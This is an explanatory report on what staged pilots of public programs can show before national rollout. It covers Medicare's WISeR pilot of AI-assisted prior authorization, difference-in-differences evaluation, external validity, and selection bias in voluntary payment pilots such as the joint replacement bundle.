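# What staged pilots of AI in public programs can and cannot reveal before national deployment

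## What is a staged pilot, and what is it meant to settle?

A staged pilot is a limited trial of a public program or system that a government runs before deciding whether to use it more widely. For example, an agency might install software in three regions to review benefit claims, leave the rest of the country as it was, and collect results for two years. Officials must then use evidence from those three regions to decide whether to expand the system nationwide, extend it to a few more regions and evaluate it again, send it back for changes, or close it. Under staged deployment, the system expands in steps, and each step depends on evidence from the one before.

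Governments now face this decision about artificial intelligence. Medicare, for example, began a six-state pilot of AI-assisted claim review in January 2026. But the longest record of such decisions is about how to pay for health care.

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people over 65 and people with disabilities. The program covers about 67 million people, according to The Conversation's *Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims* (2026). About half have traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, and the rest belong to private plans known as Medicare Advantage. A change to one Medicare payment formula can affect almost every hospital in the country, so mistakes are expensive. Every bill also leaves an administrative record, so evaluators can track spending inside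 and outside a pilot without collecting much new data.

In Section 402 of the *Social Security Amendments of 1967* (1968), Congress authorised the responsible cabinet secretary to waive Medicare's normal payment rules for "experiments and demonstration projects", to learn whether other ways of paying would make care more economical without harming its quality. Greenwald (2011) recounts in *Converting Successful Medicare Demonstrations into National Programs* that Medicare used such waivers in the late 1970s to let several states set hospital prices in advance. New Jersey's hospitals received a fixed sum per patient based on diagnosis, and research on that pilot provided background for the diagnosis-based system now used to pay hospitals nationwide.

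Most pilots did not lead to national policy, even when the results were good. In the 1990s, seven hospitals accepted a single negotiated fee for each heart bypass operation, covering both hospital and physicians. *Medicare demonstration projects* (Fiegl, 2011) reports that they had saved Medicare $42 million by 1996, but the arrangement was not expanded. Gail Wilensky, a former head of the Medicare agency, told Fiegl that pilots should include a trigger that turns a successful one into national policy. But success was rare. In 2012, the Congressional Budget Office reviewed ten major pilots, all independently evaluated, and found that most of the programs they tested had not reduced Medicare spending.

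In 2010 Congress created the Innovation Center inside CMS, with about $10 billion a decade to test new ways of paying for and delivering care. The same law let CMS expand a pilot by regulation if it passes a legal test, which includes a finding by the agency's Chief Actuary on spending. By January 2025 the center had tested 70 pilots, which it calls "models", and CMS had expanded four, according to GAO's *CMS Innovation Center* (2026). Each pilot starts with a written proposal that sets out the research questions, the measures and how participants will be chosen. Building the data systems and recruiting participants typically takes another 18 to 36 months. Though limited, these pilots can be large. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments Regarding New and Existing Payment Models* (2025) cites a CMS estimate that 57 million people received care through one or were affected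 by one between October 2022 and September 2024.

### Three uses of a pilot

In *Medicare Demonstrations*, CMS says its pilots are meant to measure the effect of possible changes to the program. Cassidy (2008) adds that a pilot lets policymakers discover the operational challenges of a change while it is still contained. In *Trying It Out*, a review for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) calls pilots that examine operations "process" pilots and those that measure effects "impact" pilots, and observes that many try to be both. He would reserve the word "pilot" for a rigorous evaluation that finishes before national rollout, while the policy can still change in response.

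Pilots are also used to build political support, though official descriptions tend to leave this out. Jowell notes that solid results can reassure a policy's backers and placate some of its opponents, and that a pilot can also postpone an awkward decision until the problem goes away. Greenwald treats Medicare's pilots as a way to learn who will object. CMS tried three times to have private Medicare plans compete by bidding, and local opposition stopped all three attempts before anyone could measure an effect.

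An English pilot in the mid-2000s had all three uses. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, reconstructed it from documents and interviews. Thirteen local authorities offered people who needed social care a personal budget to buy their own services instead of using the council's. Operational faults appeared at once. Nobody had an established way to turn a person's needs into a sum of money that the council could afford, and merging the various funding streams was largely infeasible. Meanwhile, evaluators set out to measure the effect by randomly assigning some people to receive a budget and others to wait. Less than a year in, a new minister announced that these budgets would soon become national policy. Local staff then had to explain to people in the waiting group why they could not yet have a budget, although the government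 had already decided to give one to everyone.

These uses conflict because each calls for a different design. To find faults, an agency needs a few varied sites, staff who report problems freely, and permission to change the system during the pilot. To measure an effect, it has to keep the system fairly stable and withhold it from some people or places. To win over sceptics, it will pick its most capable sites and publicise them. Ettelt and colleagues describe another English program, on remote health monitoring, in which the health department ran a trial with more than 6,000 participants to find out whether the technology worked, and at the same time commissioned a network to encourage health services to invest in it. An official who reads the final report of such a program needs to know which of these uses the design could serve. A pilot that ran smoothly has shown that the system can operate,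 but it provides little evidence about whether the system does any good.

### How evaluators measure an effect

The effect of an AI system on a person in a pilot is the difference between that person's outcome with the system and their outcome without it. Nobody can observe both. Athey and Imbens (2016) start from this problem in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*. To estimate what would have happened in the pilot without the system, evaluators use the results of a comparison group of people or places outside it.

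A comparison group is most convincing when chance decides who gets the system. Assignment then doesn't depend on anything about the people, including things no one recorded. With large enough groups, any difference in results must come from the system or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely chance alone is to produce a difference that large. Evaluators can randomise individuals or whole units, such as clinics and districts.

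Medicare has rarely done either. Greenwald cites one exception, a 240,000-person trial of support for chronically ill patients. She explains that leaving eligible people out by lottery is politically unpalatable in a public program, and that Medicare cannot tell patients which doctor to see. Randomising patients within one practice can also weaken the comparison, because a doctor who learns something from the pilot may start treating every patient differently, including those in the comparison group.

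So evaluators usually fall back on difference-in-differences. They take the change in the pilot group and subtract the change in the comparison group over the same period. The idea is old: *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, traces it to John Snow's study of cholera in 1855. The standard illustration, which *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* also uses, is a table with two groups and two periods. Suppose an agency installs an AI system to review requests for certain procedures in some counties. These invented figures give yearly spending on those procedures per insured person:

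| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot counties | $500 | $430 | −$70 |
| Comparison counties | $460 | $440 | −$20 |

Spending per person fell by $70 in the pilot counties and by $20 in the counties without the system. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, −70 − (−20) = −50, which gives a saving of $50 per person. A before-and-after comparison of the pilot counties alone gives $70, but part of that drop would probably have come without the system. Comparing the two groups only at the end gives $10, which doesn't account for the pilot counties starting out $40 higher.

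That figure assumes parallel trends, meaning that spending in the pilot counties would also have fallen by $20, to $480, without the system. Nobody can observe whether it would have. Suppose prosecutors had charged several fraudulent clinics in the pilot counties just as the system went live, which cut spending there by a further $20. Spending would then have fallen to $460 without the system, and the true saving would be $30. Evaluators commonly check whether spending in the two groups moved together in earlier years. This helps, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that trends can run parallel before a program begins and diverge afterwards.

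Medical costs also vary so widely from person to person that, according to Greenwald, an apparent saving of 5 percent or more may be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### From the pilot effect to the national effect

Suppose the evaluators got everything right, and the system did save $50 per person in the pilot counties. Athey and Imbens would say the study has internal validity, meaning that it correctly estimates the effect for the people it studied. External validity is a separate property, which is whether the effect holds for other people, places and versions of the treatment. They stress that no study design, randomised or otherwise, can guarantee external validity.

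Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Write τ(P, s, T, v) for the average effect of the system per person, where P is the group of participants, s is the share of the country that the system covers, T is the period of observation, and v is the version of the AI system, including its settings and the people who review its output. A pilot estimates

τ(P, s, T, v).

The national decision depends on

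τ(N, 1, L, v′),

where N is everyone the national program would cover, 1 means the whole country, L is the long run, and v′ stands for whatever versions the agency will be using by then. To get from the pilot effect to the national effect, change one item at a time and add up the differences:

| What changes | Difference to add |
|---|---|
| People | τ(N, s, T, v) − τ(P, s, T, v) |
| Scale | τ(N, 1, T, v) − τ(N, s, T, v) |
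| Time | τ(N, 1, L, v) − τ(N, 1, T, v) |
| Version | τ(N, 1, L, v′) − τ(N, 1, L, v) |

The middle terms cancel, so the four differences add up exactly to the national effect minus the pilot effect. The size of each difference depends on the order of the changes, because the causes interact. For example, a new version may suit some groups of patients better than others.

The people in a pilot differ from those in the national program if the participating clinics or states are unlike the rest, perhaps because they chose to join. Scale matters because a provider facing review in one county may shift business to the next, which it can't do once review is nationwide, and because an appeals office that can handle a few counties' cases may be overwhelmed by the whole country's. Over time, providers learn what the system approves, and patients who went without a treatment may get sicker only after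 the evaluation ends. The version of the system changes whenever a vendor updates the software or an agency alters a threshold or cuts the number of human reviewers.

Any of these differences can be zero, and some may offset others, but they can also reverse the decision. Suppose the system saves $50 per person in the pilot and costs $30 to run, for a net saving of $20. If the changes in people, scale and time each reduce the gross saving by $10, the national program saves only $20 per person against the same $30 cost, a net loss of $10. Every number in the pilot report would still be correct. Adding more participants from the same counties would narrow the statistical margin around the $50 but would not reveal the $30 drop in gross savings.

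Athey and Imbens suggest two partial remedies. One is to repeat the experiment in settings chosen to differ in their populations and in the details of the treatment or the share of people who receive it. The other is to reweight the results so that the participants resemble the wider population. Reweighting can correct only for recorded characteristics, and it addresses only the first line of the table. Wilensky's automatic trigger would require all four lines to be close to zero, or at least too small to change the decision.

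*External Validity* (2015) quotes a stricter standard from the economist Charles Manski, under which an experiment has external validity if the distribution of outcomes in its treatment group is the same as it would be in an actual program. The same average can come from very different distributions. An average saving of $50 per person across a thousand people could mean that each went without $50 of needless care, or that one went without a $50,000 operation.

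## What has Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot shown in its first year?

The main dispute about Medicare's six-state pilot of AI-assisted review is also whether savings come from cutting needless care or treatment that people needed. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until December 31, 2031. For a short list of services, doctors in those states must either ask for approval before treating a patient or accept a review of the claim before Medicare pays it. Private companies do the reviews with the help of AI and earn a share of what Medicare saves as a result.

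Private insurers and Medicare Advantage plans use prior authorization widely, but traditional Medicare rarely used it before WISeR. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1% of traditional Medicare's 2023 spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, was subject to prior authorization. So for most of the services in the pilot, WISeR introduced AI review and the approval requirement together, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

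### How a request moves through the pilot

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), which invited companies to take part, explains how the agency chose the services. It wanted non-emergency services that already had published coverage criteria and that cost enough, or happened often enough, for a reduction to matter. It also looked for a history of fraud or evidence of little benefit to patients. The planned list included epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The list varies by state because some coverage criteria are regional. Skin substitutes, for example, are included only where the region has an active coverage policy for them. In April 2026, CMS postponed two services, deep brain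 stimulation and a type of spinal decompression, to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes three options for a doctor who wants to give one of these treatments. The doctor can send a request with the patient's records to the vendor for that state, or to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which passes it on to the vendor. The doctor can also treat the patient without asking, but then the vendor reviews the claim afterwards and Medicare pays nothing until the review is over.

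Under CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the vendor should normally answer a request within three days, or within two if a delay could endanger the patient. An AI system may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. Once the vendor approves a request, the contractor will generally pay the claim. If the vendor denies it, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the vendor.

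The doctor can also go ahead despite a denial, after warning the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. The contractor then refuses the claim, and only at that point can the doctor or patient use Medicare's formal appeals process. If the doctor instead cancels the treatment, there is no claim to appeal. Appeal statistics therefore leave out patients who went without treatment, including any whom the vendor wrongly denied.

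CMS also plans to exempt doctors who almost always meet the criteria. In its invitation to vendors, it proposed a 90% approval rate as the threshold. The exemption would spare these doctors some paperwork, but it would also change which doctors are subject to the system while the pilot is still running.

### What vendors earn from a denial

For each denial that stands, CMS pays the vendor according to a formula, which in simplified form is

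payment = B × (1 − d) × r × q.

Here B is the average Medicare payment for the service in that region, d is a discount for claims the regional contractor would have denied anyway, r is the vendor's share of the savings, and q adjusts for the accuracy and speed of the vendor's decisions. Suppose a service costs Medicare $1,000 on average and the vendor's share is 20% (both figures are invented). If the contractor used to deny 3% of such claims, the credited saving is $970 and the vendor earns $194.

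An approval earns the vendor nothing. CMS says the quality adjustment discourages wrongful denials, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained a CMS reporting guide and found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. In the example, the vendor would still earn at least $175 for the denial.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other safeguards. CMS audits decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria, and it can withhold payment from vendors that perform poorly or remove them from the pilot. Vendors must cover the cost of every resubmission, and CMS pays them only once per patient for a given service, however many times they deny it. They also lose the payment if an appeal succeeds. These rules could deter vendors from denying everything. How well they protect an individual patient depends on how many decisions CMS audits and whether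 doctors contest denials.

The savings in this formula also differ from the effect an evaluator would want to measure. If a doctor stops requesting injections because of the paperwork, Medicare spends less, but the vendor earns nothing because it denied no request. If a patient is refused an injection and later has surgery, the formula counts the full cost of the injection as savings, even though Medicare may have spent more overall. The total savings for which CMS paid vendors would therefore not show whether WISeR saved money.

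### CMS's case for the pilot

CMS argues that WISeR doesn't change Medicare's coverage rules and only checks them earlier. A doctor who gets approval can treat a patient knowing that Medicare will very likely pay. The agency cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and research finding that Medicare Advantage patients receive 9.2% fewer such services. Some of the targeted procedures are invasive, so a patient who avoids an unnecessary one also avoids its risks.

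CMS points to its own requirement for certain hospital outpatient services as evidence that prior authorization works. Between late 2019 and late 2023, half-yearly spending on five types of treatment, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million to $35 million. This before-and-after comparison spans a pandemic, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from prior authorization. CMS also cites an earlier pilot for ambulance rides, whose evaluators found lower spending and no harm to quality or access.

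The evidence for AI was thinner, and CMS called it "nascent". CMS's main example was a Massachusetts insurer whose tool processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. CMS also cited a study in which a machine-learning system closely matched a group of physicians' recommendations about one type of back surgery. Neither example tested AI in traditional Medicare or involved a company whose income depended on denials.

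### Backlogs, denials and delays

Much of what the public knows about WISeR's first months comes from a lawsuit that EFF brought against CMS in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), published in September, presented about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints. According to the records, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that it hadn't fully tested its software and that some functions were missing. CMS kept the start date, and Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

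EFF published a second batch of records in October, with letters that CMS had sent to vendors between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the agency's complaints against four of the six companies and the replies:

| Vendor and state | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | On February 6, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
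| Innovaccer, Ohio | On February 20, CMS wrote that the online portal had missed even its extended deadline of February 5 | No written reply in the records |
| Zyter, Arizona | On February 27, CMS wrote that the company had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Said the faults were technical, did not affect clinical review, and were over by February 28 |
| Virtix Health, Washington | On March 17, CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials | No written reply in the records |

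Zyter added that it had joined the pilot about a month after the other vendors and had to prepare in a hurry. CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. Within three months, the pilot had exposed faults in software, staffing and communication, and CMS had begun pressing the vendors to fix them. CMS could have learned much of this from a few clinics before requiring review across six states. Hanson notes that the letters don't show whether these faults kept any patient from getting necessary care.

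The status reports also show that two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. These counts don't show how many patients went without treatment, because a doctor can resubmit a denied request and win approval later. CMS chose these services because it suspected that many of the claims were improper, so a high denial rate doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong.

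PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Abe Sutton, the director of the Innovation Center, expected approval rates to differ at first from those in Medicare Advantage. The article adds that approvals should rise as doctors learn what documents to send. This is plausible, but it weakens another part of the case for WISeR. If many early denials were due to missing documents, they are little evidence that the treatments were wasteful.

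The most detailed public account of delays comes from Washington. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results in a report. Hospitals said that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* says that the 16 hospitals belong to three systems, so the answers may reflect only three sets of administrative practices. The hospitals also have a financial interest in fewer reviews, and they all dealt with Virtix. The survey is good evidence that serious delays occurred in those hospitals, but it can't show how common delays were in the other five states.

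Some burdens on patients don't appear in Medicare's spending data. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, interviewed Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for spinal injections. In February he arrived to learn that he needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later. Medicare's records would show one injection, a little later than planned, but not the extra trip.

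### The dispute in Congress

The pilot also met a legal challenge. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can use a special procedure to repeal them. CMS had announced WISeR in a public notice without submitting it to Congress. Its parent department, Health and Human Services, argued that the notice was guidance and the law didn't apply. GAO disagreed in May 2026, concluding that the notice was a rule because it imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect decisions about their claims.

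Senator Ron Wyden then proposed a resolution to repeal WISeR. In mid-July, the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking it up. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that every vote followed party lines. But WISeR had also faced opposition in the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee, which in June approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare.

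That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. Congress could end WISeR through the next spending bill or under its new leadership, years before anyone can measure the pilot's long-term effects on patients.

CMS has also said that it may add vendors, regions and services to the pilot in later years. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. Some of these are urgent, so delays like those of early 2026 would matter more for them than for most of the first-year services.

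### Did patients receive fewer treatments?

In October 2026, *JAMA* published the first estimate of WISeR's effect, by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. They used Epic Cosmos, a database with more than 300 million electronic patient records. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they compared monthly use of the targeted services in the six pilot states with use in all other states and the District of Columbia. The data covered the two years before the launch and the first six months after it.

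Use of epidural steroid injections, the most common of the targeted services, fell about 15% below the level predicted from trends elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services combined fell nearly 20% below its predicted level. Neprash and Barnett found no significant change in the use of services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did. Use of those services should have fallen too if something other than prior authorization were reducing this kind of care in the pilot states.

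Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes from the study. The fourth column below is a calculation from those changes:

| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Raw shortfall in pilot states | Study's adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | 18% | About 15% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | 19% | Nearly 20% |
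| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% | 7% | No significant change |

Injections fell 7% in the pilot states and rose 14% elsewhere. For every 100 injections doctors in the pilot states gave before the pilot, they would have given 114 if use had grown as it did elsewhere. They gave 93, which is 18% fewer than expected. The difference between the two changes is 21 percentage points, a larger number because it is measured from the level before the pilot.

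Statistical adjustment accounts for the remaining gap between 18% and 15%. The raw changes are based on average counts per state, so states with many procedures have more influence on them. A model of monthly use usually adjusts for each state's normal level and for changes over time that affect every state. It can also give a percentage change in a small state more weight than the raw averages do. A three-point gap is therefore unsurprising, and both methods indicate a substantial drop.

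Use of injections fell by only 7% in the pilot states, and more than half of the estimated effect comes from growth in other states that the pilot states didn't share. Services that CMS never included in the pilot help to check whether the pilot states would otherwise have shared that growth. Those services fell 7% short in the raw data, which could reflect chance or a slightly weaker trend in the pilot states. If the same weaker trend applied to the targeted services, WISeR would still account for a large raw shortfall of about 13% in both groups of them.

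It's less clear whose treatments the study counted. The University of Minnesota describes the patients as members of traditional Medicare, but Levin-Scherz says the counts aren't restricted to Medicare patients. If he is right, the study included many people WISeR didn't cover, and the effect on those it did cover would be larger than the overall figure. For example, if traditional Medicare patients normally received half the injections and nothing changed for anyone else, a 15% drop overall would mean a 30% drop among them.

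The effect also shrank between the first and second quarters of 2026. The reduction fell from about 21% to 9% for injections and from 21% to 18% for the other services. The university suggests that vendors and clinics may have resolved early problems with the process, or that doctors may have learned how to meet the requirements. Barnett, who is also a physician, warned that the extra work might produce "relatively little change in who gets care".

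Delays could also explain part of this pattern. Suppose doctors in the pilot states would normally give 100 injections each quarter, vendors permanently block 10 of them, and six more are delayed from the first quarter to the second. Patients would then receive 84 injections in the first quarter and 96 in the second. The reduction would seem to shrink from 16% to 4%, even though vendors blocked the same share in both quarters. The long waits early in the year make some such shift likely, but its size is unknown.

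### Separating the AI from the new rule

Neprash and Barnett estimated the combined effect of everything that changed for these services in the pilot states. Doctors had to seek approval or face a review, vendors used AI to help with the decisions, and CMS paid those vendors according to what they denied. To see what a pilot would need to tell these apart, imagine the number of injections under four arrangements:

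- Y₀: no prior authorization
- Y₁: prior authorization by human reviewers, whom Medicare pays for the cost of their work
- Y₂: the same, but the reviewers also use AI
- Y₃: AI-assisted review by vendors that earn a share of the savings

The total effect is then

Y₃ − Y₀ = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁) + (Y₃ − Y₂).

The terms on the right are the effects of the rule, the AI and the payment method. WISeR has six states with Y₃, and the comparison states have Y₀. No state has Y₁ or Y₂ for these services, so the comparison reveals only the total. Very different combinations could produce the same drop of 15 injections per 100, as these invented figures illustrate:

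| What might be happening | Rule | AI | Payment method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork alone deters doctors | −15 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| AI speeds up approvals and offsets some of the deterrence | −22 | +7 | 0 | −15 |
| AI advice and the profit from denials cause most of the drop | −5 | −4 | −6 | −15 |

These possibilities call for different decisions. If paperwork alone causes the drop, Medicare could get the same reduction from its existing contractors without buying an AI system. If AI speeds up approvals, removing it would leave more patients without treatment. In the last case, CMS should worry about the payment formula and about clinicians who accept the software's advice too readily. This could happen even though a human must review each denial, because, as EFF notes, AI recommendations often influence human decisions.

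CMS could have tested the rule separately by asking its regional contractors to review WISeR's services without AI in a few more states. These contractors already handle prior authorization for certain hospital outpatient services. Comparing those states with the AI states would still not have separated the effect of the software from that of the payment method, unless CMS had also paid some AI vendors for their costs.

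Ohio may accidentally show how prior authorization affects use without AI-driven denials. If Innovaccer did approve every request automatically at first, any early drop in use there would have come from the paperwork, the delays, or doctors choosing not to request approval. But Ohio's doctors also reported waiting weeks for answers, so this would test a malfunctioning approval process, not prior authorization at its best. A result for Ohio alone would also be less certain than one for all six states.

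### Vendors, states and the official evaluation

CMS originally planned to choose one vendor for each of four contractor regions. Oklahoma and Texas would have shared a vendor, as would Arizona and Washington, so an evaluator could have compared the same company's performance in two states. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) reports that CMS instead chose six vendors and gave each one a state. Because Virtix works in only one of the pilot states, its high denial rate could reflect its software, its clinicians, or the requests that Washington's doctors send. CMS could tell these apart by randomly assigning requests in the same state to two vendors, or by having both vendors independently assess the same sample of cases.

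Having only six pilot states also limits the precision of any estimate. Researchers can use a database with millions of patients to measure use of care in Ohio very accurately, but a change in Ohio's hospitals or coverage policies can affect all the Ohio patients at once, and adding more of them doesn't average out that effect.

CMS did not choose the states by lottery. It says it considered how feasible a comparison would be, how many of the services each state used, and whether the states had a range of geographies and medical practices. It also checked which coverage criteria applied in each state. Levin-Scherz says the six states have persistently high rates of these procedures. If so, they may have had more unnecessary care to remove than the rest of the country, in which case a national program would achieve a smaller reduction.

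A fall in use also doesn't show which patients missed care they needed. Neprash said that she and Barnett can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". That would require finding out what happened to the patients who went without it. CMS plans to look for signs that their problems persisted, such as more surgery or new prescriptions for painkillers, and it may also track emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. It considers separate quality measures for every service infeasible. Its audits can catch decisions that break the coverage criteria, but a denial can follow the criteria and still deprive someone of a treatment that would have helped.

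CMS has promised an independent, federally funded evaluation, which may include surveys, interviews and site visits. The results will help CMS decide whether WISeR meets the legal requirements for expansion, including those on total cost and quality. In its invitation to vendors, CMS doesn't name a comparison group or say what size of harm the evaluation should be able to detect. Unlike Neprash and Barnett, the official evaluators can use Medicare's own claims to restrict the analysis to traditional Medicare patients and see what other care those patients received. But unless CMS changes the pilot, each state will still have only one vendor, and no state will have human reviewers applying the new rule to the same services without AI.

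## How does voluntary participation distort a pilot's results?

Most Medicare pilots let providers decide whether to take part, though doctors in WISeR's six states can't opt out of review. The Innovation Center was running 24 pilots in January 2025, and GAO counted 22 of them as voluntary. Hospitals and clinics that volunteer may differ from the rest in how much they already spend, how easily they can change, and how their spending would have changed without the pilot.

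Economists call it selection on levels when a provider joins a pilot because it would gain without changing its behaviour, for example because the pilot pays a flat price and the provider's costs are already low. The government then spends money and gets nothing in return. Selection on slopes is when a provider joins because it can change its behaviour more than others can, so the pilot attracts the providers with the most room to improve. Either kind of selection can fill a pilot with providers that spend less than those outside it.

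To tell them apart, evaluators need to know how the providers that stayed out of the pilot would have responded if included. Medicare's pilot for hip and knee replacements provided that information because of a political reversal halfway through.

### A compulsory pilot that became voluntary

Medicare normally pays separately for a patient's hospital stay, surgeon, nursing facility and home visits. Under Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR), the hospital became financially responsible for the whole episode of care, from admission until 90 days after discharge. Everyone kept billing Medicare as before, and at the end of the year Medicare settled up with the hospital. For each episode, the hospital received

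b − y,

where b is the "bundle price" that Medicare set in advance and y is the average amount that all providers claimed. A hospital with a price of $25,000 and claims of $24,000 earned a bonus of $1,000 per episode. If its claims were $26,000, it owed Medicare $1,000. CMS capped these payments and charged no penalties in the first year.

CMS calculated the bundle price from past claims, minus a small discount. At first, the hospital's own claims counted for two-thirds and its region's for one-third. By the last two years of the plan, only regional claims would count. A hospital that had always been cheaper than its neighbours could therefore expect a price above its own usual claims.

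CMS picked the participating metropolitan areas by lottery. After some exclusions, the pilot covered 67 areas, with 104 more as the comparison group. From April 2016, eligible hospitals in the pilot areas had to take part. *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) found that claims fell by about $800 per episode, or 3%, mainly because hospitals sent fewer patients to nursing facilities and similar institutions. It found no clear change in complications, emergency visits or readmissions. These results cover only traditional Medicare patients, although the same hospitals also treat people with other insurance.

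Medicare saved nothing because it paid the reduction in claims to the hospitals as bonuses. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, summarises the study in *Voluntary Regulation* and attributes the lack of savings to bundle prices that were too high.

In September 2016, Representative Tom Price led a letter from 179 members of Congress that called mandatory participation unethical and unauthorised. Price then became the cabinet secretary responsible for Medicare, and in December 2017 CMS made participation voluntary in the 33 of the 67 pilot areas with the lowest past spending. Of the 279 hospitals there, 73 stayed and the rest went back to normal payment. Einav and colleagues note that such low participation is typical of Medicare's voluntary payment programs, which have attracted between 15% and a third of eligible providers.

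The researchers could now compare the hospitals that stayed with those that left, using data from before anyone had a choice:

| Average per episode | Hospitals that stayed | Hospitals that left |
|---|---|---|
| Claims before the pilot | $26,146 | $27,776 |
| Effect of the pilot on claims while it was compulsory | −$791 | −$665 |
| Effect on claims for nursing facilities and similar care | −$518 | −$176 |

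The hospitals that stayed had been about $1,600 cheaper than the others before the pilot began, which is evidence of selection on levels. The evidence for selection on slopes is weaker. These hospitals had also reduced their total claims by $126 more than the others, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The gap for nursing facilities is less likely to be due to chance, though it shrank when the researchers adjusted for each hospital's earlier trend.

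Einav and colleagues then built a statistical model of how hospitals respond and whether they stay. They estimated that claims under normal payment average about $25,000 per episode and that the average reduction is about $250. The trial's estimate was much higher, at $800, but it came from comparing metropolitan areas rather than from modelling individual hospitals with assumptions about how their reductions vary. Both estimates are small compared with the differences between hospitals, whose usual claims have a standard deviation of about $5,000. The bundle prices captured only part of that variation, so for most hospitals the decision to stay depended far more on what they already spent than on what they could save.

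### How a hospital can earn a bonus for changing nothing

The model's rule for joining has two parts. Let λ be a hospital's claims under normal payment. Suppose that reducing claims by e dollars costs the hospital e²/(2ω) in staff time and effort, where ω is larger for hospitals that can economise easily. In the pilot, each dollar of reduction adds a dollar to the bonus, so the hospital keeps going until the next dollar would cost a dollar to achieve. That happens at e = ω. The hospital then gains ω from lower claims, spends ω/2 on the effort, and keeps the other ω/2. It joins if

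(b − λ) + ω/2 > 0.

Selection on levels comes from b − λ, the bonus for changing nothing, and selection on slopes comes from ω/2. The table applies the rule to four invented hospitals with equal numbers of patients and a bundle price of $25,000:

| Hospital | Usual claims (λ) | Reduction if it joins (ω) | Cost of the effort | Bonus or penalty | Net gain | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $23,000 | $0 | $0 | +$2,000 | +$2,000 | Yes |
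| B | $27,000 | $0 | $0 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 | No |
| C | $25,100 | $600 | $300 | +$500 | +$200 | Yes |
| D | $27,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | No |

Hospital A earns $2,000 per episode without changing what it does. Hospital D could reduce its claims the most, but it stays out because its claims start too far above the price.

Once the pilot is running, claims at the two hospitals that joined, A and C, fall by an average of $300 per episode, all of it at C. An analyst who compared them with B and D, which didn't join, would report savings of $3,250 per episode, because claims average $23,750 at A and C and $27,000 at B and D. The pilot raises Medicare's average payment across the four hospitals from $25,525 to $26,000 per episode, because Medicare pays $25,000 at A and C and $27,000 at B and D. If all four had to take part, it would pay $25,000.

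Raising the bundle price doesn't solve the problem. At $26,100, D would join and reduce its claims by $2,000, but A's bonus would rise to $3,100 and Medicare's average cost to $26,325.

Difference-in-differences would avoid the analyst's mistake. Of the hospitals that joined, A's claims didn't change and C's fell by $600, while claims at the other hospitals stayed the same, so the method correctly gives an average reduction of $300. But this is the effect only on the hospitals that joined. If the program became compulsory nationwide and these four were typical, the average reduction would be $650, because D would have to take part. Unless evaluators also count the bonuses, they will report a saving in claims while Medicare spends more.

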